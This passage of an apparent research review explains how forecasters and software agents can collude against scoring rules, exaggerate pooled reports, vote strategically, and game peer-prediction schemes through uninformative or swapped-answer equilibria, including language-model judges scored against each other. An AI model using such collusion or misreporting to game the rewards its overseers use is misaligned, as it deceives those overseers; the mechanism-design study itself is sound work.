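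Neither expert would do this alone. The 0.4 expert expects its own score to fall by 0.099 if it reports 0.62, and the 0.8 expert expects its score to fall by 0.075. If each receives only its own score, they need a side payment to divide the gain. Under a team-total reward they don't, because each member receives the full extra 0.184. The agreement is still not an equilibrium, since the 0.4 expert expects to raise the total by a further 0.099 if it goes back to reporting 0.4. The experts therefore need a binding agreement or someone who submits both reports for them. Chun and Shachter give the example of a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what the original forecast would have earned, and submits the compromise instead. The portal is certain to make a profit, even if its owner knows nothing about the event and the forecasters never learn that they joined a coalition.

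The proof treats the experts' beliefs as fixed. If they disagree because they have seen different evidence, talking may change their minds, and they may then honestly give the same report. Arbitrage threatens honesty only if they still disagree after talking.

An organiser who receives two reports of 0.62 cannot tell that the experts disagreed, give more weight to the one she trusts, or build up a record of who is accurate. She also cannot reliably work out what they believed, because many joint reports are profitable. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, consider three experts who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, their total reward is certain to rise if they all report the same number, anywhere from 0.546 to 0.637. Chun and Shachter note one case in which coordination does no harm. If the organiser uses only the average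 of the forecasts, and experts rewarded by the Brier score all report their average belief, she gets the same number as she would from honest reports.

Competition doesn't reliably prevent arbitrage. Relative rewards sum to zero, so the whole group cannot gain, but a smaller coalition can gain at everyone else's expense. If the experts who believe 0.4 and 0.8 are two of four forecasters paid by relative log score, the pair still gains about 0.123 when both report 0.62. Chun and Shachter prove that in a large group with equal stakes, a coalition of half the members can expect the largest total gain.

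### Contracts that rule out a certain gain

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper scheme could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close in 2020, with a scheme that works if nobody may report a probability too near 0 or 1. As the permitted range widens, however, the payments it may require grow exponentially. Neyman and Roughgarden found a scheme without this restriction. For m experts, each receives

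Q(own report) − (m − 1)² × Q(average of the others' reports) + α × (average probability the others gave to what happened).

Here Q is the Brier score rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and α is a constant. For an event that either happens or does not, α must be negative or at least 4(m − 1)². An expert acting alone cannot influence the last two terms, so it does best by reporting honestly.

The second term is sized so that a coalition's total payment depends only on the average of its members' reports. The three experts above have beliefs that average exactly 0.6, so if they all report 0.6, they gain nothing under either outcome. Under the ordinary Brier score, the same move earned them 0.14. They can still change their average, but the third term ensures that this lowers their total under at least one outcome.

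This protection makes an expert's payment depend heavily on the other experts' reports. When α is only slightly below zero, those reports can move the payment about (m − 1)² times as far as the expert's own report can. In a group of ten, that is 81 times as far, so it would be hard to judge an expert's skill from its earnings.

Neyman and Roughgarden point out that the contract prevents experts from colluding for a guaranteed gain, but not for an expected one. Suppose three experts all believe an event has probability 0.5. The contract penalises each of them when the others are accurate, so they can agree to be inaccurate. If all three report 1 instead of 0.5, each expects to earn 1.5 more, although if the event happens, each earns less than they would have by reporting honestly. Even agents with identical beliefs therefore have a reason to misreport together. Neyman and Roughgarden left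 open whether any strictly proper contract can prevent such expected gains.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes two schemes to close the gap. One randomly divides the experts into pairs and pays each its own Brier score minus its partner's. The other places them in a random ring and pays each its own score minus that of the expert behind it. Payments within a pair always sum to zero, so the two partners cannot raise their total, and the same is true of the ring as a whole.

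Edwards's schemes still fail against a coalition smaller than the whole group. For example, two of four experts might hold beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 and agree to both report 0.6. If the draw pairs them with each other, they lose nothing. If it pairs them with the other two experts, which happens two times in three, their total payment rises by 0.08 whatever the outcome. Each expert is equally likely to be paired with any of the others, so an expert's average payment over the draws is its own score minus the others' average score. The ring gives the same average payment, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that this relative reward is open to arbitrage.

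### When the organiser scores only the merged forecast

Suppose two agents report, the organiser averages their reports, and both receive the Brier score of the average. An agent that believes 0.7 and expects its teammate to report 0.5 wants the average to be 0.7, so it reports 0.9 instead of 0.7. By its own belief, this raises the expected score from 0.78 to 0.79. With two teammates at 0.5, it would have to report 1.1, so it reports 1 and the average reaches only 0.67.

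This exaggeration helps the team if the teammate reports 0.5 because it knows nothing. The agent's belief then reflects all the team's evidence, but if the agent reported that belief honestly, the teammate's 0.5 would pull the combined report toward 0.5.

If both agents have evidence, the best report depends on how much of that evidence they share. Say each agent starts with a probability of 0.5 and then sees a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. If both clues point to the event, each agent's own probability rises to 0.7, but the two clues together justify about 0.845. The agents can make their average report correct if each reports 0.845 when its clue is favourable and 0.155 when it is not. If their clues conflict, the average is 0.5, which is also correct. If both agents had read the same clue, the correct probability would be 0.7, and reporting 0.845 would count one piece of evidence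 twice.

| Beliefs | What the agents assume | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7, same clue | Each wrongly expects 0.5 from the other | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7, separate clues | Each knows how the other reports | 0.845 and 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 0.7 and 0.7, same clue | Each knows the other's report | Any pair that averages 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 and 0.75 | Neither will change its mind | 0.4 and 1 | 0.7 |

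In the first row, both agents overshoot, and their expected score falls to 0.75, below the 0.79 that honest reports would have given. In the last row, the agents push the average in opposite directions. The 0.75 agent raises its report to 1 to increase the average, and the 0.7 agent compensates by lowering its own to 0.4, even though it thinks the event will probably happen.

An agent that believes 0.7 may therefore report 0.4, 0.7, 0.845 or 0.9. Someone who sees one of these reports cannot recover the belief without knowing what the agent assumed about its teammate. The merged forecast may still be excellent, as it is when the clues are separate.

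The agents misreport because a plain average is often the wrong way to combine evidence. If the organiser knew that the clues were separate, she could multiply the agents' odds instead. Two honest reports of 0.7 would then give 0.845, and neither agent could improve the merged forecast by misreporting, so honesty would be an equilibrium under the same reward.

Exaggeration caused by rivalry can also improve a combined forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a finding by Lichtendahl and colleagues that someone seeking advice can benefit from making experts compete. Each expert then emphasises what only they know, so the forecasts overlap less and the combined forecast is more accurate. An organiser who needs only the combined forecast can therefore benefit from dishonest reports.

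### Voting against one's own evidence

Voting, a cruder way of merging opinions, can also reward an agent for misreporting to people who want exactly what it wants. Earlier arguments for majority decisions, going back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, had assumed that each voter votes for the option she thinks more likely to be right. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that voting this way is often not an equilibrium.

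A vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and the split is itself evidence. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority whether a program contains a certain bug, and all share a reward if the decision is right. The chance of a bug is 50%. If there is one, each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding it, and nobody raises a false alarm. A reviewer who finds nothing puts the probability of a bug at 37.5%, so her honest vote is "no bug".

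Her vote decides the outcome only if the other two disagree. In that case, if both vote honestly, one of them must have found the bug, so it exists. She should therefore vote "bug" even though she has found nothing and thinks there probably isn't one.

McLennan replied in 1998 that in a team with common interests, the best joint strategy is always an equilibrium. If one member could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, so it would not be the best strategy. Strategic voters can therefore do at least as well as honest ones if they settle on the right equilibrium.

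In the example, the team does best when one reviewer always votes "bug" and the other two vote honestly. The majority then votes "bug" whenever either honest reviewer finds one, and the team is right 82% of the time. If all three vote honestly, at least two of them must find the bug, and the team is right only 67.6% of the time. McLennan's result supports the quality of the team's decision but not the honesty of each vote, because one of the three votes in the best equilibrium contains no information.

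The result doesn't show that a team will reach its best equilibrium. If all three reviewers always vote "no bug", no single reviewer can change the decision, so none gains by voting differently. This is also an equilibrium, even though the team is right only half the time.

### Agents that leave the work to others

The proofs so far assume that the agents start with their evidence. If gathering evidence takes effort, agents who share a reward may honestly report poorly informed beliefs.

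In 1982 Holmström analysed a team whose members divide all of its output among themselves, when nobody can observe how hard each one works. A member bears the whole burden of her effort but receives only part of what it produces. Suppose effort e adds e to the output and is as unpleasant for the member as losing e²/2 of output. She would choose e = 1 if she kept everything she produced, but in a team of ten that divides the output equally she chooses 0.1. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing the whole output makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. The team needs an outsider who can pay the members more than the team produces, or keep part of the output when it falls below the efficient level.

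Someone who trains software agents with numerical rewards doesn't face this budget limit. She can credit every agent with the full team total, because she can create as many points as she needs. Each agent then has at least the usual reason to improve its own forecast, since its own score is part of that total.

Rewarding agents for a pooled forecast can reduce their effort, even when every agent receives the full score. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.5, but studying the question would move its estimate to either 0.8 or 0.2. Under an individual reward, studying raises its expected Brier score by 0.09. If the organiser instead scores the average of ten reports, and the other nine agents report 0.5, the agent can move the average to at most 0.55 or at least 0.45 after studying, which raises the expected score by only 0.0275. An agent that will study only for a gain of more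 than 0.05 therefore studies under the individual reward but not under the pooled one. The team as a whole loses, because all ten members would have gained 0.0275 each.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies how to choose the bonus and team size together. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus b for every unit of a team measure, which equals the agents' total effort plus random noise. An agent whose effort has cost parameter c chooses effort b/c. The agents dislike variable pay, so the designer must compensate them for the risk a bonus creates. This risk increases with team size because the noise grows, so the best bonus is smaller in a larger team. Effort stays below the level the designer would choose if she could observe it directly.

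If the designer can also choose the number of agents, she should respond to a noisier measure mainly by making the team smaller. When the variance of the noise grows as a power γ of team size, the best bonus is a fraction (γ − 1)/γ of the value of a unit of output, however noisy the measure is. For γ = 2, the bonus is half that value, and agents exert half the ideal effort.

Holmström's agents work too little because they divide a fixed output, while Ray's do so because they dislike variable pay. If Ray's agents were indifferent to risk, the designer would pay each of them the full value of its work, so the result depends on software agents having this dislike. Ray suggests that they might, because a run of low payments could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, but an agent trained only to maximise its average reward has no such aversion. The model has no forecasts or messages, so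 it concerns how much agents work and not whether they tell the truth.

The designer may need to monitor parts of the team more closely. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) let her divide the agents into groups and observe each group's joint performance. They show that if she wants working to be the only equilibrium, she should always use all her monitoring capacity.

### When a shared reward makes honesty the best choice

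In 1973 Groves described a way to pay a group's members so that honest reporting is each member's best choice, whatever the others report. A coordinator asks each member how much it values each option, then picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each member receives its own actual value from that option plus the values the others reported for it.

Suppose two agents could use the same hour of machine time. Agent 1 could produce 5 points with it and agent 2 could produce 8, and the hour goes to whichever reports more. If each agent earns only its own points, agent 1 gains by claiming 9. Under Groves's scheme, agent 1 earns 5 if it gets the hour and 8 if agent 2 does, so it does better when agent 2 gets it. More generally, agent 1 earns more by getting the hour only if agent 2 reports less than 5. Reporting its true value of 5 therefore gets agent 1 the better outcome whatever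 agent 2 reports.

The payment uses the others' reported values. If the coordinator paid the actual total instead, honesty would still be an equilibrium, but it would no longer be best against every report the others might make. Suppose agent 2 could produce 8 but reported 3. Agent 1 would then do better to report 2, so that agent 2 got the hour.

In a Groves scheme, the coordinator picks the option that is best if everyone is honest, so an agent that wants the best total has no reason to misreport. In the pooled forecast, an agent exaggerates to compensate for an average that combines the reports poorly. The same explanation applies to the earlier example of a teammate who listens too little.

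The scheme can be expensive, because the coordinator pays out the total many times over. She can reduce the cost by charging each agent an amount that its own report does not affect, such as the total that the others could have reached without it. Researchers have since tried such a charge on language-model agents. Groves schemes are also open to collusion. Suppose there is no charge and agent 2 reports 100 instead of 8. It still gets the hour and its own payment doesn't change, but agent 1 receives 100. The two agents can raise each other's payments in this way without lowering their own.

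Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied messages that nobody scores or checks, which economists call cheap talk. In their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver hears the sender's message and chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the action it wants.

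If the receiver believed every message, the sender would always add b, and the receiver would learn to subtract it. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. The maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Sender's bias b | Most intervals the sender can reveal |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (the message carries no information) |
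| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0 | No limit |

With a bias of 0.1, for example, the receiver can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.3. She chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below, so 0.31 and 0.99 lead to the same action.

This is a strong argument for sharing rewards among agents that advise one another. A shared payoff brings b towards zero, which allows more precise messages. It does not guarantee them, because there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the message, so the sender has no reason to make it informative.

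A shared reward can add a lot of noise to each agent's learning signal. Suppose 100 agents are each rewarded with the sum of all their Brier scores, and each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total then has a standard deviation of 3. An agent testing whether a new way of reporting adds 0.01 has to detect that difference despite the variation in 99 other scores.

Wolpert and Tumer developed difference rewards to deal with this problem. An agent receives G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with its own replaced by a fixed default), where G is the team's score. If G is a plain sum and no agent influences another, the other 99 scores cancel. The standard deviation falls back to 0.3, and the agent needs about a hundredth as many trials to detect the same improvement. But the subtraction doesn't change which report is best for the agent, so in the averaging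 example the agent that believes 0.7 would still report 0.9.

### Paying members to correct the group

Rewarding individuals for accuracy can also harm a group, even if everyone reports honestly. If all members look for the single best clue, they end up with the same information, and merging their opinions adds nothing. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) describes this failure in a population whose members copy the strategies of better-rewarded neighbours. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports a related effect in people, who moved towards the group's average when they could see others' answers and earned rewards for their own accuracy.

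Wang and colleagues proposed a different payment in 2025. Each member receives its opinion multiplied by the group's error (the true value minus the group's prediction). If the group's prediction is too low, members with higher opinions earn more. The payment favours clues the group has neglected, so the population keeps a mixture of strategies. In simulations, the population eventually predicts almost perfectly when the right answer depends on a weighted sum of the clues.

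For harder problems, the 2026 paper divides about 10,000 individuals into 101 groups. Each group votes, and the majority of the groups' verdicts becomes the population's prediction. A member receives the payment only if its opinion could change its group's verdict. On four test problems with two clues each, the population's predictions were right 92% to 97% of the time. A single vote among the whole population did no better than chance when the answer flipped each time a clue crossed a threshold.

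These results show that rewarding contributions to the group can work better than rewarding individual accuracy, but not that the reward encourages honesty. The simulated individuals copy one another and never decide whether to report what they believe. An agent that did choose its report would have a reason to exaggerate. The reward is proportional to the size of the agent's opinion, so if it expected a large group to predict too low, it would do best by stating the highest opinion allowed. In the layered version, exaggeration is even more attractive because larger opinions are also more likely to change a group's verdict.

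All of these payments require a way to measure what the group achieved or what each member added. Sometimes only the members know who contributed. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, study a group that divides a joint reward according to its members' ratings of one another. An agent that honestly rates its three teammates 2, 9 and 6 out of 10 may instead give each of them 1 to look better by comparison. If no agent's ratings affect its own share, that temptation disappears, but so does any reward for rating carefully, and members can still agree to favour one another. Carvalho and Larson cite a study of student teams in which some members agreed to give one another identical ratings. Their scheme adds a payment for honesty by scoring each agent's ratings against those that other agents give.

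## Peer prediction, which scores agents against each other's reports

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but for some reports the outcome is never known. Nobody can look up whether an essay is well argued, and an overseer may be unable to check a language model's answer to a hard question. Peer prediction handles these cases by rewarding each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports. Honest agents who examine the same thing tend to give related answers, which the organiser can reward, but agents can also give related answers without examining anything.

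### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest payment rewards an agent for giving the same answer as a peer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how this can punish honesty. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer concludes that the product is probably bad, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

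Peer prediction turns each buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report. If a buyer says she is dissatisfied, the organiser calculates that the next buyer will report satisfaction with probability 0.54. If she says she is satisfied, he calculates 0.71. He then pays her the log score of that forecast, using the next buyer's report as the outcome. A dissatisfied buyer also believes the probability is 0.54, so she expects a score of −0.69 if she reports honestly and about −0.75 if she lies. As long as the next buyer is honest, this is an ordinary proper scoring rule and honesty is her best choice.

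The organiser can also multiply all the payments by a constant to make attention worth a buyer's effort, or to outweigh her interest in a particular verdict. But he has to know the figures of 50%, 85% and 45%, and the buyers have to agree with them. A buyer with other information about the product might distort her report to bring the organiser's forecast closer to her own.

A more serious problem is that honesty is only one equilibrium. Suppose both buyers always claim to be satisfied. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and would score only ln 0.54 = −0.62 by saying anything else. If both were honest, they would average −0.63. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports do not depend on what the agents observed. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings for the simplest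 case, with two agents, one task and two possible answers. In that case, every scheme that collects only answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that gives the agents higher scores.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

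The product example shows why this can favour an honest minority. If the product is bad, 55% of buyers are dissatisfied, but honest buyers predict only 39% on average. If it is good, 15% are dissatisfied, and honest buyers predict 31% on average. A dissatisfied buyer thinks the product is bad with probability 0.79, so she expects dissatisfaction to be more common than the average prediction, even though she expects only 46% of buyers to be dissatisfied. The method still assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs about products in general.

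*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The paper reports that the scores heavily penalised claims to recognise the nonexistent ones, and that paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

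If agents answer several similar questions, the organiser can measure how often they would agree if they answered without looking at the questions. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a scheme based on this idea for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to any number of answers and called this version Correlated Agreement.

For tasks with two possible answers, the rule has the organiser pick a task that both agents answered and give each agent 1 point if their answers match. The organiser then compares one agent's answer to a second task with the other agent's answer to a third, and subtracts 1 point from each agent if those match. The agents do not know in advance how the organiser will use each task.

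Suppose two honest agents each say "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of shared tasks. One agent's answer to a task is unrelated to the other's answer to a different task, so those two answers match 50% of the time.

| What the agents do | Matches on the same task | Matches across different tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
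| One is honest, one always says "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both swap every answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One is honest, one swaps | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Rewarding only agreement would give the agents 0.8 for honesty and 1.0 for always saying "yes". Correlated Agreement gives them 0.3 for honesty and 0 for always saying "yes". It also gives them a reason to do the work, because an agent that answers without looking scores zero on average.

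Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, because if one agent does it, the other scores zero whatever it reports. The rule only ensures that agents score lower in this equilibrium than when they both report honestly.

If both agents swap every answer, saying "yes" when they mean "no" and "no" when they mean "yes", they score as well as if they were honest. Each gets 0.3 and would score lower by changing alone. The organiser cannot detect the swap by comparing reports, since swapped answers match as often as honest ones. He needs outside information, such as the correct answers to a few tasks or which answer should be more common. The latter would not help in this example because both answers are equally common.

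With more than two possible answers, agents can support each other without matching. If one grader gives an essay 3 out of 5, another grader may be more likely than usual to give it 4. For each pair of answers i and j, Shnayder and colleagues calculate

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the agents observe i and j on the same task. Correlated Agreement treats the pair as a match if Δ is positive. In the yes-or-no example, Δ is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for matching answers and −0.15 for different ones. An honest agent's average payment is the sum of the positive values, which is again 0.3.

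Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the evidence pays strictly less. This property, which they call informed truthfulness, still allows some misreports that use the evidence to pay as much as honesty. For example, suppose that a grade of 3 or 4 counts as a match with either a 3 or a 4, and with no other grade. A grader who reports every 3 as a 4 then loses nothing, so the payment gives her no reason to distinguish the two.

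### What the guarantees assume

The proofs assume that the tasks are independent and statistically alike, and that each agent uses the same strategy on all of them. If the organiser knows which pairs of answers are positively correlated, two agents and three tasks are enough for the proofs to hold. If the organiser has to learn this from the reports, many tasks are needed, because otherwise an agent's own reports could noticeably change the rule that scores them.

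The agents also must not have an easier way to agree than by examining the evidence. Suppose two reviewers check programs for bugs and agree 80% of the time, as in the table. They could instead say "bug" whenever a program is longer than 100 lines. If half the programs are that long, the reviewers agree on every program and still say "bug" half the time. Correlated Agreement then gives them a score of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0.3 they would get by looking for bugs. Gao and others raised this kind of objection in 2016, and Shnayder and colleagues discuss it. The theorem remains correct because it compares only strategies based on the evidence the agents are supposed to use.

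Correlated errors are a similar problem. Miller and colleagues assume that, once the product's quality is known, one buyer's experience gives no further information about another's. But two reviewers who learned from the same faulty manual make the same mistakes, and they earn more than two equally accurate reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated. Both may be honest, but the organiser pays them partly for their shared errors.

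Coordination is a threat in peer prediction because agents who coordinate control the reports they are scored against, whereas the forecasters in the earlier arbitrage examples were still scored against a real outcome. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each agent's partner at random after the reports are in, which makes private deals harder but does not prevent a convention that everyone follows.

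### Thresholds, prizes and effort

The usual proofs also assume that an agent values every extra point equally. That assumption fails if a student cares only about a letter grade or if an organiser keeps only agents that score above a threshold.

Suppose two honest reviewers each report a bug in 10% of programs. They both report one in 2% of programs, both report none in 82%, and disagree on 16%. Their score is the rate at which they agree on the same program minus the rate at which their reports match across different programs. Honest reports therefore score 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02 on average, while always saying "no bug" scores zero. Now suppose the organiser makes only one comparison and pays a fixed fee unless the score is negative, which happens when the reviewers disagree on the shared program but match across different ones. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest reviewer loses the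 fee with probability 0.16 × 0.82, or about 13%, and one who always says "no bug" loses it with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. A reviewer is therefore more likely to be paid for always saying "no bug" without looking at the programs.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, define a stronger guarantee that prevents this. It requires that, when the others are honest, an agent is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then a best reply for any agent that prefers higher scores, however it values them. They know of no existing scheme that naturally satisfies this condition without strong assumptions about the agents' evidence.

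As in forecasting contests, the organiser can restore honesty by using each agent's score to set its chance of winning a fixed prize. This works for any truthful scheme with bounded scores. Miller and colleagues had already suggested the method for agents who dislike risk.

The lottery discards most of the information in the score. In the yes-or-no example, it converts a score between −1 and 1 into a probability of winning between 0 and 1, so an honest agent wins 65% of the time and one that always says "yes" wins 50%. Without the lottery, the average score over 100 independent comparisons would typically fall within about 0.06 of its expected value, so an honest agent's 0.3 would be easy to distinguish from zero.

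Zhang and colleagues recover some of this information by splitting the tasks into batches, running a lottery for each batch and averaging the results. With ten batches, the honest agent still averages 0.65 and the lazy one 0.50, but the typical variation falls from about 0.5 to about 0.15.

They also propose a rule, Enforced Agreement, for questions with two answers. The organiser fixes how many times each answer should appear in an agent's reports. If an agent gives one answer too often, the organiser flips randomly chosen reports until the count is right, then pays agents when their reports match, so overusing the more popular answer no longer helps. In their simulations, payments usually responded more clearly to effort under this rule than under other rules with the stronger guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to questions with three or more answers.

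Despite these difficulties, organisers have a reason to want prizes for rank, which can motivate full effort for much less money than paying per point. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) considers a worker who can spend $10 worth of effort and score 10 on average, or spend $9 worth and score 9.9. To make full effort worthwhile, the last 0.1 points must earn the worker at least $1, so each point must be worth at least $10. If scores can fall to zero and payments cannot be negative, the organiser pays at least $100 on average for $10 worth of effort. Prizes for rank can avoid this expense because a small improvement in score can change a worker's place.

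As with prizes for the best forecast, a prize for the top peer score rewards strategies that make scores more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose adding random noise to every score. Suppose a misreport doubles the standard deviation of a worker's score from 1 to 2. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, the misreport raises the total standard deviation only from 5.1 to 5.4, but it lowers the expected score as much as before. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that enough noise restores honesty in a winner-take-all contest if scores follow a bell curve. The noise makes effort harder to detect, but in simulations based on real data, prizes still motivated effort more cheaply than payments proportional to the score.

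### How people play the game

People may not choose honesty even when it is the equilibrium that pays the most. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in an online experiment with 1,988 players and 861 games.

Players imagined that they were children visiting one of two houses on Halloween. Both houses gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other. Each player privately received a sweet from the same unknown house and reported which kind it was. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier reports. The instructions explicitly allowed players to claim either sweet.

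The payments came from a scheme by Jurca and Faltings that includes the original method of Miller and colleagues as a special case. Honest reporting was an equilibrium in every group treatment.

| Treatment | Average payment per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 if all are honest, $1.50 if all say "M&M's" | About 46% of games ended with everyone saying "M&M's" |
| 2 | $0.98 if all are honest, $1.50 if all give the same answer | 36% ended with everyone saying "gummy bears" |
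| 3 | $0.90 if all are honest; identical answers are not an equilibrium | No game ended in honesty |
| 4 | $0.50 if all are honest, $0.15 if all give the same answer | No game ended in honesty |
| 5 | $0.90 whatever the player says, playing alone | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first two treatments, at most 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Players in the second treatment had no financial reason to prefer one sweet to the other. They settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of all sweets), and some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

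The fourth treatment is the most relevant to later schemes such as Correlated Agreement, because honesty paid more than giving identical answers. This discouraged identical answers, but only 16% of players were honest throughout, so making honesty the better-paid equilibrium was not enough. However, the players may not have worked out that honesty paid well, because the payment table was complicated. Correlated Agreement may be easier or harder to understand than the rule they faced.

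Gao and colleagues changed two things at once in the comparison with flat pay, because players in the fifth treatment also played alone. The game also showed players their sweet, so they had nothing to investigate. If finding the truth took work, flat pay would give them no reason to do it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people can learn to misreport when their pay depends on peers' reports, even if honesty would otherwise have been the easy option.

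Other tests have been more favourable. In a 2012 survey by John and others, described by Gao and colleagues, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when Prelec's method rewarded honesty than those in a control group did. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an opinion-poll platform and found that they performed similarly. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Its questions had many possible answers, which made it harder for people to settle on the same one without talking, whereas the Halloween game had only two answers and showed players what the others were doing.

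### Agents that learn from their payments

Software agents may reach an equilibrium by trial and error instead of reasoning about it. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents that repeatedly receive a yes-or-no signal and choose whether to report it truthfully, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no". After each round, the organiser pays an agent 1 if its report matches the other agent's current report, and subtracts 1 if it matches the other agent's previous report. This payment rule adapts Correlated Agreement to a sequence of rounds.

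A standard requirement for a learning method is no regret, which means that in the long run the agent does about as well per round as it would have with the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that this does not ensure honesty. For any scheme that depends on a fixed number of recent reports, two agents can follow a sequence of answers that ignores their signals and still have no regret.

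They get a better result for agents that choose strategies by how much each would have earned so far. The running total for always saying "yes" stays between −1 and 1, because a match that adds 1 in one round subtracts 1 in the next. The totals for honesty and swapping always add up to zero, so whenever one falls the other rises.

Suppose honest reports would match 80% of the time, as before. If both agents mostly tell the truth, honesty gains about 0.3 per round and becomes more attractive to both. Swapping gains the same amount if both mostly swap. If one tells the truth and the other swaps, each loses about 0.3 per round until one of them changes. Feng and colleagues prove that the agents eventually both tell the truth or both swap.

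The current version of the paper corrects the theorem by adding the condition that, as one strategy pulls ahead, the agents stop experimenting with the others quickly enough. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the leading strategy still approaches 1, but the proof does not rule out that the agents will keep occasionally choosing other strategies forever.

The paper's simulations add little support. They ran each learning method 400 times for 800 rounds, but their measure of convergence included agreement on an uninformative answer. The code also generated signals that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, according to the revised paper. The proof covers only pairs of agents with two possible signals and four simple strategies, whereas a language model can vary its strategy from question to question.

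The theorem still suggests that agents that start out mostly honest are more likely to end up honest, because success reinforces whichever strategy both agents already favour. Language models usually start with a tendency to answer correctly, which the four-strategy agents lacked.

### Language models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to models that check another model's work. One model generates answers, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. Each judge is scored against the other judges' verdicts, then adjusts its probabilities of saying "correct" or "incorrect" to raise its score. The models' weights do not change. The generator receives the majority verdict as feedback.

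Kong's score uses a determinant. For each pair of judges, the organiser makes a table of how often they gave each combination of verdicts. Suppose on ten answers both said "correct" four times, both said "incorrect" four times, and they disagreed once in each direction. The determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one judge always says "correct", one row of the table is all zeros, so the determinant is zero. The organiser calculates a determinant for each of two separate batches of answers and multiplies the two determinants to get the payment.

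Under the usual assumptions, no strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty, whatever the other judges do. But a judge that swaps all its verdicts earns the same as it would by being honest, even if no other judge swaps. Swapping changes both determinants from 15 to −15, so their product is still 225. Under Correlated Agreement, the same judge would have earned −0.3 instead of 0.3.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with models of about 7 billion parameters on four sets of exam questions. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, the majority was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best of four comparison methods. On ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, the majority was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

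These gains do not show that the judges became more honest. On MMLU, two judges started at 42% and 46% accuracy and a third at 63%, and all three finished between 68% and 69%. If the early verdicts reflected what the weaker judges believed, the rewards moved their reports away from those beliefs and towards those of better-informed peers. Alternatively, the weaker judges may have known more than their first verdicts revealed. The results also do not isolate the effect of the determinant, because none of the comparison methods rewarded the three judges simply for agreeing with one another.

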